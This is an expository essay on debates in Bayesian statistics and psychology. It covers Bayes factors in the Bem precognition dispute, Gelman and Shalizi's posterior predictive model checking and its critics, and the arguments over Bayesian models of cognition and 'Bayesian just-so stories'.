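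Pooling alone would have greatly strengthened Bem's case. His nine main results combine to a z of 6.66, and with about 1,000 participants, even the wide default prior gives a Bayes factor of roughly 100 million. Rouder and Morey's figures are much lower mainly because they counted different results. Calculating a Bayes factor assumes that the data included are all the relevant data, so it doesn't correct for a researcher who tests five kinds of picture and emphasises the one that worked. Wagenmakers and colleagues had criticised this selective emphasis before they calculated anything, and that criticism was the more important half of their article.

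New data did more to settle the matter. In *Correcting the Past* (2012), Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues repeated the procedures of Experiments 8 and 9 with 3,289 participants and found no effect. The average effect across all attempts to replicate those two experiments was 0.04, which did not differ from zero. Experiment 9 had given the highest Bayes factor under both priors. Bem and others later gathered 90 experiments in a meta-analysis, *Feeling the future* (2015). A sceptic who reviewed it in the Center for Open Science's *Bem is Back* (2014) objected that most of the studies were older than Bem's article, and preferred one good experiment with a preregistered analysis.

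### Replies to the charge of arbitrariness

Defenders of Bayes factors say that the prior should matter, because the prior under the alternative determines what the alternative predicts. A theory that allows any rate from 0 to 1 makes only a vague prediction, so 60 right answers can't support it much. The Bayes factor gives more support to a theory that predicted 0.5 to 0.7, which was specific and correct, and less to one that predicted 0.7 to 0.9, which was specific but wrong. Comparing only how well the models fit would not work, since a model with a free rate always fits at least as well as one that fixes the rate at 0.5.

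This reply works well when the prior expresses a theory. Psychologists often know something useful about the size of an effect, for instance that a new treatment is unlikely to work better than the established one, or that an effect should be about as large as in earlier studies. The reply is much weaker for a default prior. If the null beats the wide Cauchy prior, the result counts against a prediction that no one made. *Why Bayesian Psychologists Should Change the Way They Use the Bayes Factor*, a response to the argument over Bem, lists the failure to turn prior knowledge into priors as the first problem with how psychologists use the method. It borrows Savage's remark about people who want the Bayesian omelette without breaking the Bayesian egg. Researchers who do use defaults should at least choose ones that lead to well-calibrated conclusions.

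As a practical remedy, researchers can also report the Bayes factor for a range of priors. For the discs, a psychologist could print the table of four priors and add that BF10 cannot exceed 7.5 under any prior. Readers would learn that the evidence against guessing is modest at best. But as the exchange with Bem showed, the range has to include the priors that an opponent would choose. Wagenmakers and colleagues also advise researchers to report p-values and Bayes factors together and to say so when they conflict. This is sensible, but it leaves readers to decide what to believe when the choice between the two matters.

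### Testing or estimating

Some Bayesians prefer not to calculate Bayes factors. Wetzels and colleagues (2011) wrote that psychologists could keep their p-values, pay more attention to effect sizes and confidence intervals, or make the radical change to Bayesian methods such as Bayes factors. But a Bayesian can also take the second option, by reporting the posterior distribution of the effect.

For most purposes, Kruschke recommends estimating the effect with a credible interval and deciding in advance which effects are too small to matter. If the whole interval lies among those negligible effects, the researcher can accept that the effect is practically zero. If the whole interval lies outside them, the researcher can reject that claim. Otherwise the question stays open. This method avoids most of the trouble with priors, because a moderately wide prior hardly changes the interval, but the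 researcher must defend the choice of which effects count as negligible.

Gelman's reasons are more about what the hypotheses mean. He and Yao accept Bayes factors when the possibilities are truly separate, for example whether or not a person was at the scene of a crime. They object when a researcher takes a quantity, such as a slope, that could have any value and treats "zero" and "not zero" as two rival models. For prediction, they would combine the models, weighting them according to how well the combination predicts. They also admit that nobody can supply realistic priors for everything, and they say the trouble comes from averaging over a quantity that the researcher has refused to model.

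Defenders of testing answer that some null hypotheses should be taken seriously as exact claims. Some laws of physics state that a quantity does not change at all, and a psychologist may want to argue that two conditions make no difference to memory. An estimate made with a smooth prior can't support such a claim, just as the flat prior couldn't support exact guessing. Precognition is a good example for their side, because almost everyone who doubts it thinks the effect is zero rather than small.

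For the participant with the discs, estimation and testing give answers that seem contradictory. Estimation with a flat prior gave a probability of 0.98 that the participant does better than chance. A test with even prior odds and the same flat prior under the alternative gives a probability of 0.52 that the participant is purely guessing, or 0.19 with the prior from 0.5 to 0.7. The psychologist has a reason to test for guessing if the disc may have been too faint to see at all. If everyone can see the disc a little, exact guessing was never plausible, and it is more useful to estimate how far the rate is above one half.

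## Checking Bayesian models against data, from 2010

Estimating the participant's true rate and testing for guessing both assume a constant rate, and neither would reveal the mistake if the participant learned the task halfway through. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2013) argued that the best Bayesian work consists largely of finding such mistakes. They drafted the article in 2010, but Gelman recalls in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics (with all the discussions!)* that a couple of statistics journals didn't want it. The article appeared in a psychology journal, with five commentaries and a reply.

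Gelman and Shalizi object to what they call the usual story about Bayesian inference, in which a scientist lists the possible models, gives each a prior probability, and updates those probabilities as data come in. The model with the highest posterior probability is the one currently favored. They think this story describes good practice poorly and is harmful as advice. They had met Bayesian statisticians who saw no point in checking a model's fit because they considered Bayesian models subjective by definition and therefore untestable.

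### Rich and poor voters

Gelman and his colleagues wanted to know how income affects voting in each American state. They began with a logistic regression:

log odds of voting Republican = a + bx

Here x is a voter's income category, from −2 for the poorest to 2 for the richest. Each state has its own a, which describes how Republican it is overall, but all states share the same b. If b is 0.3, for example, in any state where middle-income voters split evenly, 35% of the poorest voters and 65% of the richest vote Republican.

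When the researchers plotted each state's survey results beside the fitted curves, the two didn't match. They then let the income coefficient, b, differ by state, and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election this model failed too, especially when they looked at ethnic groups separately, so they let the curves bend.

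The researchers used Bayesian inference to fit models with many parameters to a survey that had few respondents in some states, and then used graphs to find out what was wrong with the models. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

Gelman had a similar experience in the 1990s, when he and Gary King studied what happens after a state redraws its electoral districts. In the usual model, redrawing shifts the bias between the parties by a constant amount. A graph showed that past bias predicted future bias much less well in states that had redrawn their districts. Redrawing mainly reduced existing bias, an effect that a model with a constant shift could not have revealed.

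### When every candidate is wrong

Updating could not have exposed these mistakes, because Bayes' rule only moves probability between the candidates on the list. Suppose a coin is fair, but someone considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads with probability 0.25 or 0.75, and starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.75 by 3 and each tail divides them by 3, so the odds depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, as with the poker chips.

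In 1,000 tosses, a fair coin produces a surplus of at least 32 heads or 32 tails about a third of the time. If there are 516 heads and 484 tails, the odds favor 0.75 over 0.25 by 3³², or nearly two quadrillion to one, even though both values are equally far from the true probability of 0.5. A coin that lands heads three quarters of the time should produce about 750 heads, so anyone who compared that prediction with the actual 516 would immediately reject 0.75 as well.

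The general result uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a candidate is from the truth. For each possible observation, take the logarithm of its true probability divided by its probability under the candidate θ. The divergence d(θ) is the average of this quantity over the observations that the true process produces. It is zero for a candidate that matches the truth exactly. If d* is the smallest divergence on the list, then after n observations, under fairly mild conditions, the posterior is roughly proportional to

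prior × exp(−n(d(θ) − d*))

A candidate that is further from the truth than the best one therefore loses probability exponentially. The table applies this to a fair coin.

| Candidates | Divergences | Odds after 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.144 and 0.144 | Usually enormous, in a direction set by chance |
| 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.087 and 0.020 | About 10²⁹ to 1 for 0.60 |
| 0.40 and 0.42 | 0.020 and 0.013 | About 1,700 to 1 for 0.42 |

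The second pair comes from *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024), where it shows how more data can make predictions worse. Before any tosses, averaging the two candidates gives heads a probability of 0.45, which is nearly right, but after many tosses the prediction is 0.60. Yang and Zhu (2018) discuss the third pair in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*. They found that strong support for the worse of two wrong models arises when the models err in opposite directions, and that the data favor the better model when both err in the same direction.

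Real comparisons can behave like the first pair. According to *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020), the posterior often puts nearly all its probability on one model, and a moderate change in the data can move that probability to another.

Still, finding the nearest candidate can be useful. In *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, neuroscientists compared several models of how brain cells connect. When they left the true model out of the comparison, most of the probability went to the one or two models that resembled it most. Nearly all the models that ended up with no probability were very different from the true one, so ruling them out was sound.

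But the nearest candidate may still be wrong about what a scientist wants to know. Suppose the participant with the discs got 25 of the first 50 trials right and 35 of the last 50. The best-fitting constant rate is 0.60, which is too high for the first half and too low for the second.

Gelman and Shalizi argue that a Bayesian who tries to solve the problem by adding "none of the above" to the list is making more than a small technical correction. Someone would have to say how probable the data are if the truth is something nobody has thought of, and the answer could change the other probabilities substantially. Savage avoided this difficulty by limiting his theory to small worlds.

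### Simulating data from the fitted model

Gelman and Shalizi recommend a posterior predictive check, in which the analyst simulates data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. Gelman, Meng and Stern had developed the method in 1996, building on earlier work by Donald Rubin and others. For the discs, the check has four steps:

1. Choose a quantity T that would reveal the suspected problem. Here T is the number right in the second half minus the number right in the first half, which is 10.
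2. Draw a rate at random from the posterior, Beta(61, 41).
3. Simulate 100 trials at that rate and calculate T for them.
4. Repeat the second and third steps thousands of times, and find the proportion of simulations in which T is at least 10.

This proportion is the posterior predictive p-value, Pr(T(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(y) | y), where y is the real data and yʳᵉᵖ is a simulated data set. Here the p-value is about 0.026, so a participant with a constant rate would rarely improve this much.

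The result depends on T. If the psychologist had chosen the total number of right answers as T, the p-value would have been about 0.5, whatever the order of the trials. The constant-rate model is therefore adequate for someone who only wants to predict total scores under the same conditions, but not for someone studying how people learn.

Gelman and Shalizi prefer graphs to p-values, because a graph also shows the direction of the misfit. They already know that their models are false and that enough data would reject any model in social science, so they want to learn how a model fails and whether the failure matters. They also think people can see that a model fails before they have a rival to replace it. For example, physicists knew by 1900 that Newton's theory had problems, partly because of Mercury's orbit, although they did not yet have relativity.

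When two rival models are both plausible, Gelman and Shalizi would rather combine them than choose between them. For example, political scientists have debated whether voters prefer the party closest to their own views or one that takes their side more strongly. Gelman and Shalizi would fit a larger model in which voters do some of each.

### Testing the prior

The simulated data depend on the prior as well as the likelihood, so a check can also expose a bad prior. The table shows the probability that each of the three psychologists assigns to at least 60 right answers in 100, before and after updating on the real score of 60.

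| Prior | Before updating | After updating |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Mild, Beta(10, 10) | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Strong, Beta(500, 500) | 0.035 | 0.05 |

The psychologist with the strong prior should worry, because even after updating, the model makes a score as high as the real one fairly improbable. The check doesn't help choose between the flat and mild priors. David Cox had objected that a personal prior, unlike a likelihood, cannot be tested. This example partly answers his objection, since data can count against a prior that makes a definite prediction.

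Gelman and Shalizi conclude that a prior is one of a model's assumptions and need not express anyone's beliefs. They point out that statisticians who think a model is false can't sincerely spread a total probability of 1 over its parameter values. They compare the prior to a regularization device, which keeps estimates from reacting too strongly to accidents in the data, as the prior for the cancer rates in small counties did. Mark Andrews and Thom Baguley, who edited the discussion, agreed that people should keep, revise or abandon priors according to how well those priors suit the data.

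### Whether the check is Bayesian

Gelman and Shalizi describe their method as "non-Bayesian checking of Bayesian models". The analyst sees a misfit between the model and the data and changes the model, without calculating the probability of anything new. Changing a model this way isn't conditioning, and Gelman and Yao later discussed how this threatens coherence.

Kruschke agreed that checks are necessary but thought they could and should be Bayesian. He generated 50 data points from a gentle curve with a few outliers, and fitted a straight line with normally distributed errors. A graph made the curve fairly obvious. To measure the curvature, he defined a test statistic, T, as the total height of the two end points above the line minus that of the two middle points. The p-value was 0.116, so the check did not reject the straight line.

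Kruschke next fitted a larger model that allowed for a curve and for outliers. Its coefficient for the curve was 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26, so the curve was clearly real. He also showed that the opposite mistake, rejecting a true model, is possible. The larger model had the same form as the process that generated the data, but he looked at its residuals until he noticed an odd twist among the outliers. A T designed to measure this twist gave a p-value of 0.032, low enough to reject the model by the usual convention.

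The first example is less damaging than it looks, because Kruschke's T used only four of the 50 points, and a better T might have detected the curve. But an analyst who knows enough to design a good T for a curve could usually add a curve to the model and estimate it, as Kruschke recommends. The estimate is also more informative than a p-value, because it includes the size of the curve. A check without an alternative is most useful when the analyst can see that something is wrong but doesn't know what to add.

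Kruschke also suggested that looking at a graph may itself be Bayesian inference, if perception works as Bayesian models of the mind propose. In *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’* (2013), Gelman and Shalizi allowed that he might be right. They imagined programming a computer to do all of data analysis, but could not say how it would judge whether simulated data differ from real data in an important way. They did not accept his view that an analysis should penalise complex models.

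A reader of Gelman's blog raised the related objection that nobody would call a model inappropriate without at least informally giving it a low probability. Gelman replied that checking may well be an approximation to Bayesian inference, but that he doesn't assign such probabilities when he checks a model. He distrusts them, as he distrusts Bayes factors, because they are sensitive to the prior.

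Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, also accepted the need for checks but wanted to keep Bayesian inference about hypotheses central. Their humble Bayesian calculates how strongly the data support each hypothesis, then asks whether the models are good enough for the result to apply to the real world. They objected to treating priors as regularization devices. If the prior for the participant's rate isn't a genuine probability distribution, it is unclear what the posterior means, or why data simulated from it should resemble the real data.

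This objection is strong, and Gelman and Shalizi largely conceded it. They had argued that strong assumptions are useful because they can fail, and a researcher who won't fully commit to the prior has less to learn when the model fails. But they still considered the probabilities of whole models useless.

Model checking can also be defended within a subjective Bayesian view. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *Model checking is to Bayesian data analysis as unit testing is to software engineering* argued that a statistical model describes a person's uncertainty, usually imperfectly, and a check can reveal that the description is wrong. For example, a psychologist who sees scores of 25 and 35 may realise they never believed the rate was constant and had assumed it only to simplify the calculation. If people could state their uncertainty exactly, they would only need to update on the data,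 without checking the model.

The defence explains why a subjective Bayesian might use checks, but people shouldn't need real data to find out what they believed beforehand. The psychologist could imagine scores of 25 and 35 and ask whether they would be surprising. The defence also doesn't cover everything that checks can find, because real data can reveal that a belief was stated accurately but was wrong. If the third psychologist sincerely expected guessing as firmly as Beta(500, 500) implies, a poor fit counts against the opinion, not the description of it.

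### What a misfit is evidence of

Mayo (2013), in *The error-statistical philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, welcomed the article as a break with standard Bayesian philosophy, but thought it made testing look too simple. An improbable result doesn't by itself count against a model. If a participant is guessing, any particular sequence of right and wrong answers in 100 trials has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, yet one of these sequences has to occur. Mayo requires evidence of an effect that researchers could reproduce.

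Mayo also asks what a researcher may conclude after establishing that the misfit is real. The philosopher Pierre Duhem observed that scientists derive predictions from several assumptions together, so they can't tell from a failed prediction alone which assumption is false. The participant's improvement from 25 to 35 might be due to learning, a brighter screen, or streaks in which one right answer makes the next more likely. Mayo calls it a fallacy to treat the misfit as evidence for the first explanation that comes to mind. She recommends listing all the assumptions and testing them in a sensible order, with the likelihood before the prior.

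Passing a check can be just as hard to interpret. Mayo counts a pass as evidence for a model only if the test was severe, meaning it would probably have found an error if there was one. Suppose the psychologist treats a p-value below 0.05 as a failure. If the participant's true rate rises from 0.5 to 0.7 halfway through, the model fails the check about 60% of the time. If the rate rises from 0.55 to 0.65, the model fails only about 24% of the time, so a pass is only weak evidence against slow learning.

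Gelman and Shalizi had also stressed severity, and they had a partial answer about the voters. Income mattered less in richer states, a pattern that random error would be unlikely to produce. But they admitted that they had no general rule for when a discrepancy matters or what to do about it, and wrote that they were "still struggling with this issue in our applied work".

In *Comment on Gelman and Shalizi* (2013), the medical statistician Stephen Senn objected that when a researcher checks a model and then chooses another because it fits the data, the final analysis does not reflect the whole procedure. Suppose the psychologist adds learning to the model only when the check fails. With 50 trials in each half, the check fails only if a participant improves by at least about 18 percentage points. If participants really improve by 10 points, every participant for whom the psychologist reports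 learning will seem to have improved much more than that. The credible interval from the final model does not account for this selection.

Gelman and Shalizi did not know how serious the problem was, and suggested studying it in simple cases with a fixed rule for changing the model. They also accepted Senn's point that other methods of regularization could have produced similar results about voters. His point weakens their examples as an argument for Bayesian methods, but not for checking models.

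In *How to practise Bayesian statistics outside the Bayesian church* (2013), Denny Borsboom and Brian Haig questioned how much model checking has to do with choosing theories. They observed that Bayesian philosophy of science is mainly about which theory to accept, while a statistical model is often only indirectly connected to a theory. A psychologist who rejects a model with a constant rate, for instance, has not rejected the theory that people assume light comes from above. This distinction makes it easier to discard models freely, but it also means that a model's good fit doesn't confirm a theory. Borsboom and Haig wanted a fuller philosophy that also explains how researchers build and confirm models, and Gelman and Shalizi agreed that their own was incomplete.

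### Using the data twice

Critics also complain that a posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit and test the model. In the table of priors, for example, the mild prior gives a score of at least 60 a probability of 0.22 before updating and 0.43 afterwards, because updating moves the predictions towards the score that the psychologist is about to test.

When a model is true, an ordinary test gives a p-value below 0.05 about one time in twenty. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) explains that posterior predictive p-values lack this property even in very large samples. They can be too close to 0.5, which lets bad models pass. One remedy is to fit the model to part of the data and test it on the rest, but this wastes information. Other corrections exist but are hard to apply to many models.

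Mayo thinks using data twice is a problem only if it changes how often the test errs. Using the data twice hardly matters for the difference between the two halves, because fitting a constant rate uses only the total score. If the psychologist fits the model to the first 50 trials alone and predicts the last 50, the probability of at least 35 right is again about 0.026. But with a flat prior, using the data twice makes a check of the total score almost useless, because the model has already been fitted to the number it is supposed to predict.

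In an exchange with the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, Gelman defended posterior predictive checks by separating model checking from hypothesis testing (*Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, 2014). He already knows that the model is false, so he isn't trying to control how often he rejects a true one. This is a reasonable defence for a researcher deciding what to fix next. But a psychologist who publishes the p-value as evidence that participants learned needs to know how often the check would indicate learning when there was none.

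## The dispute over Bayesian models of the mind, from 2011

Gelman and Shalizi wanted statisticians to change a model whenever it fitted the data badly. At about the same time, critics of Bayesian models of the mind complained that theorists did this and then presented the revised model as evidence that people reason well. The psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love opened the dispute in 2011 with an article attacking what they called Bayesian fundamentalism.

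### What the models claim

The neuroscientist David Marr held that scientists can explain a mind at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the mind solves and what a good solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the steps the mind follows, and the implementation level covers how neurons carry out those steps. Most Bayesian models of cognition describe only the problem and its ideal solution. In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) compare these models to aerodynamics, which explains what a wing has to achieve without describing a bird's muscles.

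Some of these models leave the theorist much more freedom than others. In one of Hahn's examples, an experiment by Harris and Hahn, participants played police officers and judged how likely it was that a body lay in a certain area of a map, given reports from witnesses who were not fully reliable. The task fixed the prior probabilities, so the model had no free parameters.

In a simplified version, the body is equally likely to be in any of ten areas. Each witness names the right area with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Each report multiplies the odds on the named area by 0.6/0.044, or 13.5. One report raises the probability of that area to 0.60, and a second witness who independently names the same area raises it to 0.95. The theorist has nothing to adjust, so if people answer 0.75, the model's prediction is wrong.

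John Anderson's model of how people sort unlabelled objects into categories is very different. If a category already holds nₖ of the n objects sorted so far, the prior probabilities for the next object are

P(joins category k) = c × nₖ / ((1 − c) + c × n)

P(starts a new category) = (1 − c) / ((1 − c) + c × n)

The coupling parameter, c, is a free parameter that determines how readily new categories form. The table applies the formulas to a seventh object when the first six are divided into one category of four and one of two.

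| c | Joins the four | Joins the two | Starts a new category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

If the object's features are five times as probable in a new category as in either old one, the posterior probability of a new category is 0.88 when c is 0.1, but only 0.08 when c is 0.9. The model also can't evaluate every possible way of sorting the objects, since even ten objects can be sorted in 115,975 ways. It has to approximate, and different approximation methods give different predictions.

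### Priors chosen after the results

According to Hahn's summary, Jones and Love argued that most Bayesian models are hardly constrained, because theorists rarely use evidence about mental processes or measure the environment. They also thought that many of the models repeat explanations from older theories of mental mechanisms.

Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), documented the charge of flexibility in more detail. The title alludes to Rudyard Kipling's children's stories about how animals got their features. They argued that a theorist can choose the prior, the likelihood and the utility function, which measures what a person wants, after seeing how people behave, so almost any behaviour can come out as nearly optimal. They did not object to Bayesian methods for analysing data.

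One of their examples is the illusion that objects move more slowly when contrast is low, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained this illusion in 2002 with a prior that favours slow movement. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 40 km/h, and the eye registers 60 km/h. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 km/h in clear air, the posterior mean is 56 km/h. If fog increases that standard deviation to 30 km/h, the posterior mean drops to 38 km/h.

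Weiss and his colleagues admitted that they had no direct evidence for this prior. Other researchers then found that people often overestimate higher speeds at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli replied that the model could fit such results with a prior that rises again at high speeds. This example is damaging because a prior that can be adjusted to fit either result doesn't predict which one will occur. Theorists could meet the objection by measuring how fast things usually move and using those measurements as the prior.

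Football penalties are another example. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball goes, but they nearly always jump early. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie suggested that goalkeepers feel worse about conceding a goal after standing still, and that jumping is optimal once the utility function includes this feeling. Bowers and Davis find this reasonable, but if goalkeepers had waited, a theorist could have called that optimal too, with a utility function that counts only goals.

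They also criticise the Bayesian Reader, Dennis Norris's model of how people recognise written words. The prior for each word was originally its frequency in the language. People also recognise words faster if they learned them early in life, and Norris suggested that the prior could include this. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Norris, reply that rival modellers have the same freedom to choose what they build in. They add that modellers who use simulated neural networks often build in the logarithm of a word's frequency because it fits the data, while Norris at least had a reason for using frequency. This is a fair defence of the original prior, but it doesn't justify the later additions.

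### Four cards

The two sides also disagreed about Peter Wason's card problem, a test of reasoning. Four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other". Only an A paired with another number would break the rule, so the logically correct choice is to turn over the A and the 7. Most people choose the A, and many choose the 2, which can't refute the rule.

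In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that these choices are sensible if people want to learn as much as possible about whether A and 2 go together. In a simple version of their calculation, either the rule has no exceptions or the letters and numbers are unrelated, and both are equally likely. Suppose one card in ten has an A and one in five has a 2. Turning over the A is certain to reveal a 2 if the rule holds, and has a probability of 0.2 of doing so if it doesn't. Finding a 2 there therefore raises the probability of the rule from 0.50 to 0.83, and finding any other number lowers it to zero.

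The table gives the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, from turning over each card. The uncertainty before turning any card is one bit. In the last column, seven cards in ten have an A and eight in ten have a 2.

| Card | A and 2 rare | A and 2 common |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| K | 0.01 | 0.17 |

When A and 2 are rare, the two most useful cards are the ones people usually choose. Everyday rules often concern rare things too. Someone who suspects that a certain mushroom makes people ill would learn more by asking sick people what they ate than by asking healthy people, few of whom will have eaten it.

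The explanation depends on people assuming that A and 2 are rare, although half of the cards in front of them show one or the other. Bowers and Davis add that the assumption fails in a related task, in which participants are told the rule and then judge whether a 2 follows from an A. A meta-analysis of 65 experiments on such inferences found that the model fitted only if the probabilities were fairly high. Oaksford and Chater answered that people treat a rule as a guess in the card problem and as a fact in the other task. They also said that some failures might come from the algorithm, which their theory does not describe. Bowers and Davis ask what could refute the theory if its defenders can always attribute its failures to the algorithm.

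The answer about guesses and facts is plausible, but it came after the results. The assumption about rarity can be tested, though. According to the table, people who know that A and 2 are common should turn over the 7. Hahn also credits Oaksford and Chater with making the field more precise. Before 1994, psychologists of reasoning mostly described effects in words, but afterwards even rival theories began to predict numbers.

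### Films, pharaohs and cakes

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked two groups of undergraduates, one of 208 and one of 142, to make everyday guesses, such as how long a man who is now 39 will live or how much a film that has taken $10 million will earn in total. Each student made one prediction on each of five topics. The starting numbers varied, so the researchers could compare the median answer for each number with a Bayesian model's prediction.

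Let t be the amount so far, such as a man's current age, and T the total, such as his lifespan. The model assumes that someone is equally likely to come across the man at any point in his life, so the likelihood of t is 1/T for any T larger than t. The prior comes from real records, such as the earnings of 5,302 films. The prediction is the median of the posterior, so the true total is equally likely to be above or below it.

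The best way to guess depends on the shape of the prior. Men's life spans roughly follow a normal curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. The prediction is therefore about 75 for a young man, and slightly more than his present age for a very old one. Film earnings follow a power law, in which most films earn little and a few earn enormous amounts. If the prior is proportional to T^(−γ), the posterior probability that the total exceeds x is (t/x)^γ. This is one half when

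x = 2^(1/γ) × t

For films the multiplier is about 1.5, so a film that has taken $40 million should take about $60 million in total. For the reigns of pharaohs, the prior is proportional to T × exp(−T/β), and the prediction is t + β × ln 2. The records give a β of 9.34 years, so the prediction adds about 6.5 years to the time the pharaoh has already ruled.

The students' median predictions were indistinguishable from the model's for life spans, film earnings, film running times, poem lengths and the terms of members of Congress. They were also close for cake baking times. The researchers left out marriages because 52% of students said marriages last forever.

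The guesses for pharaohs were too high. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked another 35 students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, and the median answer was 30 years. This implies a β of 17.9, which adds about 12.4 years to the time already reigned, and the model then matched the original guesses closely. They changed the prior after seeing the results, but they took the new one from different people answering a different question, which is much better than choosing whatever prior fits. They had no records of telephone waiting times and chose the prior that fitted best, so those answers couldn't count against the model.

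In 2008 Mozer, Pashler and Homaei showed that a much simpler model, in which each simulated person remembered only two cases, could produce the same results. The comparison used medians, which can hide how little each person knows. For example, suppose students asked about an 18-year-old man each recall two men who have died, and average their ages at death. One student might answer 62 and another 85, but the median of forty such answers would be close to 75. The experiment therefore showed that the group's predictions reflected real frequencies, but not that any one student had an accurate prior.

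Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish ran new experiments in 2009, and the Bayesian model fitted the results better than the model with two memories. Bowers and Davis consider this insufficient, because the researchers still hadn't compared the Bayesian model with plausible rivals. The students might know that men live to about 75, and add a few years if the man is already older. This rule would explain the answers about life spans, but a similar rule for films, based on average earnings, would not lead people to increase each amount by half.

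### Faults of the models or of the framework

In 2011, Chater, Noah Goodman and colleagues replied to Jones and Love in *The imaginary fundamentalists*. They agreed that Bayesian fundamentalism would need correcting if it existed, but denied that it did. They said Bayesian researchers already study algorithms, measure the environment and compare models.

Griffiths and colleagues likewise deny that their usual aim is to show that people are optimal. They use the optimal solution to a problem to explain why people behave as they do. They call this a teleological explanation, one that refers to a purpose. Without it, they think, scientists could know every mechanism in the brain and still not know why the brain has them. They compare this to studying a pocket calculator without realising that it does arithmetic.

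Bowers and Davis (2012) replied that, in practice, researchers also treat a successful model as evidence of optimality. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had done so when they concluded that everyday judgments follow "the same optimal statistical principles as perception and memory". Griffiths and colleagues call the pair's study one of the rare cases that set out to make a claim about optimality. They agree that such claims need strong constraints on the assumptions, and say that the measured priors supplied them.

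On flexibility, Griffiths and colleagues distinguish a model, which makes claims about one task that an experiment can refute, from a framework, which is a set of tools for building models. Researchers judge a framework by whether it leads to new and successful predictions. Griffiths and colleagues compare it to the germ theory of disease, which no single experiment could refute either. They also argue that other kinds of model have as many adjustable parts, and that Bayesian models seem more flexible only because the theorist has to state the prior openly.

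Hahn makes a related distinction between vague and flexible models. If a model is vague, nobody can tell which results would contradict it. Anderson's model is flexible because its predictions change with c, but they are specific for any given c. Researchers have therefore been able to compare it with rival models, and some of the rivals did better. However, a theorist who can choose c freely has more chances to make the model succeed.

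Hahn also answers the charge that Bayesian models only repeat older theories. Hahn and Oaksford studied the argument from ignorance, such as "ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't". Some arguments of this form are good, although philosophers traditionally treated it as a fallacy. Suppose tests would detect a harmful drug 90% of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 5% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the odds that the drug is safe are multiplied by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. The failure to disprove ghosts is nearly as probable if ghosts don't exist as if they do, so it hardly changes the odds. The Bayesian account predicts which arguments people will find convincing, and Hahn says that in many of these cases no other theory makes any prediction.

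In *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, Marcus and Davis (2013) added the charges that researchers select which tasks they report and which models they apply to them. This Davis is the computer scientist Ernest Davis, not Bowers's co-author Colin Davis. The choice of task clearly matters, because people are close to optimal when asked about life spans, but most get it wrong when asked about a positive test for a rare disease. Goodman and colleagues replied in 2015 that the criticisms were useful to consider but did not reveal a systematic problem with probabilistic models.

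Hahn mainly objects that the critics made their charges at "the wrong level of generality". If some Bayesian models have no free parameters, Bayes' rule can't be what makes others too flexible. This is correct, so critics should direct their complaints at particular models. But Jones and Love had said only that the faults were frequent, and Hahn concedes that the charges may be fair for many models.

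Neither side established how common the faults are, so the critics haven't proved their claim about typical practice and Hahn's reply hasn't refuted it. Bowers and Davis picked examples that supported their case, while Hahn picked examples for their variety, including some of Hahn's own studies. To settle the matter, someone would have to take a representative sample of published models and count how many took their priors from independent evidence.

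### What people do and what they should do

In 2011, Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans objected more broadly to normativism, the idea that psychologists should understand human thinking by measuring it against a standard of correct reasoning, such as Bayes' rule or logic. They thought researchers who accept this idea are tempted to conclude that people do reason a certain way because they ought to, or that a way of reasoning must be right because people use it. They wanted psychologists to describe thinking without judging it.

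Hahn agrees that both inferences are fallacies but denies that Bayesian theorists need either. The case for Bayes' rule as a standard rests on arguments such as those about bets and accuracy, not on how people behave. When theorists reason from the standard to behaviour, they only presume that people are probably doing something sensible, and they drop that presumption if the evidence goes against it. Listeners do the same when they choose the most sensible interpretation of an ambiguous remark.

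The presumption can be useful. People are more willing to accept a medical treatment when told that its survival rate is 80% than when told that its mortality rate is 20%, although the two mean the same thing. Craig McKenzie suggested that doctors tend to mention survival when they recommend a treatment, so the wording usually carries information, and people expect the same in the laboratory. Bowers and Davis object that a theorist can always find some assumption that makes a mistake look reasonable. This is a real danger, but McKenzie's assumption is about how speakers choose their words, which researchers can study directly.

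### Minds with limited time

Griffiths and colleagues say that the brain can't compute optimal solutions to most realistic problems. They give the example of smell, for which they count about 1,000 receptors. Humans have closer to 400 working types, but even if each could only be on or off, there would be about 10¹²⁰ possible patterns, far too many for exact inference about what caused an arbitrary one. Griffiths and colleagues therefore look for approximations that a mind could compute.

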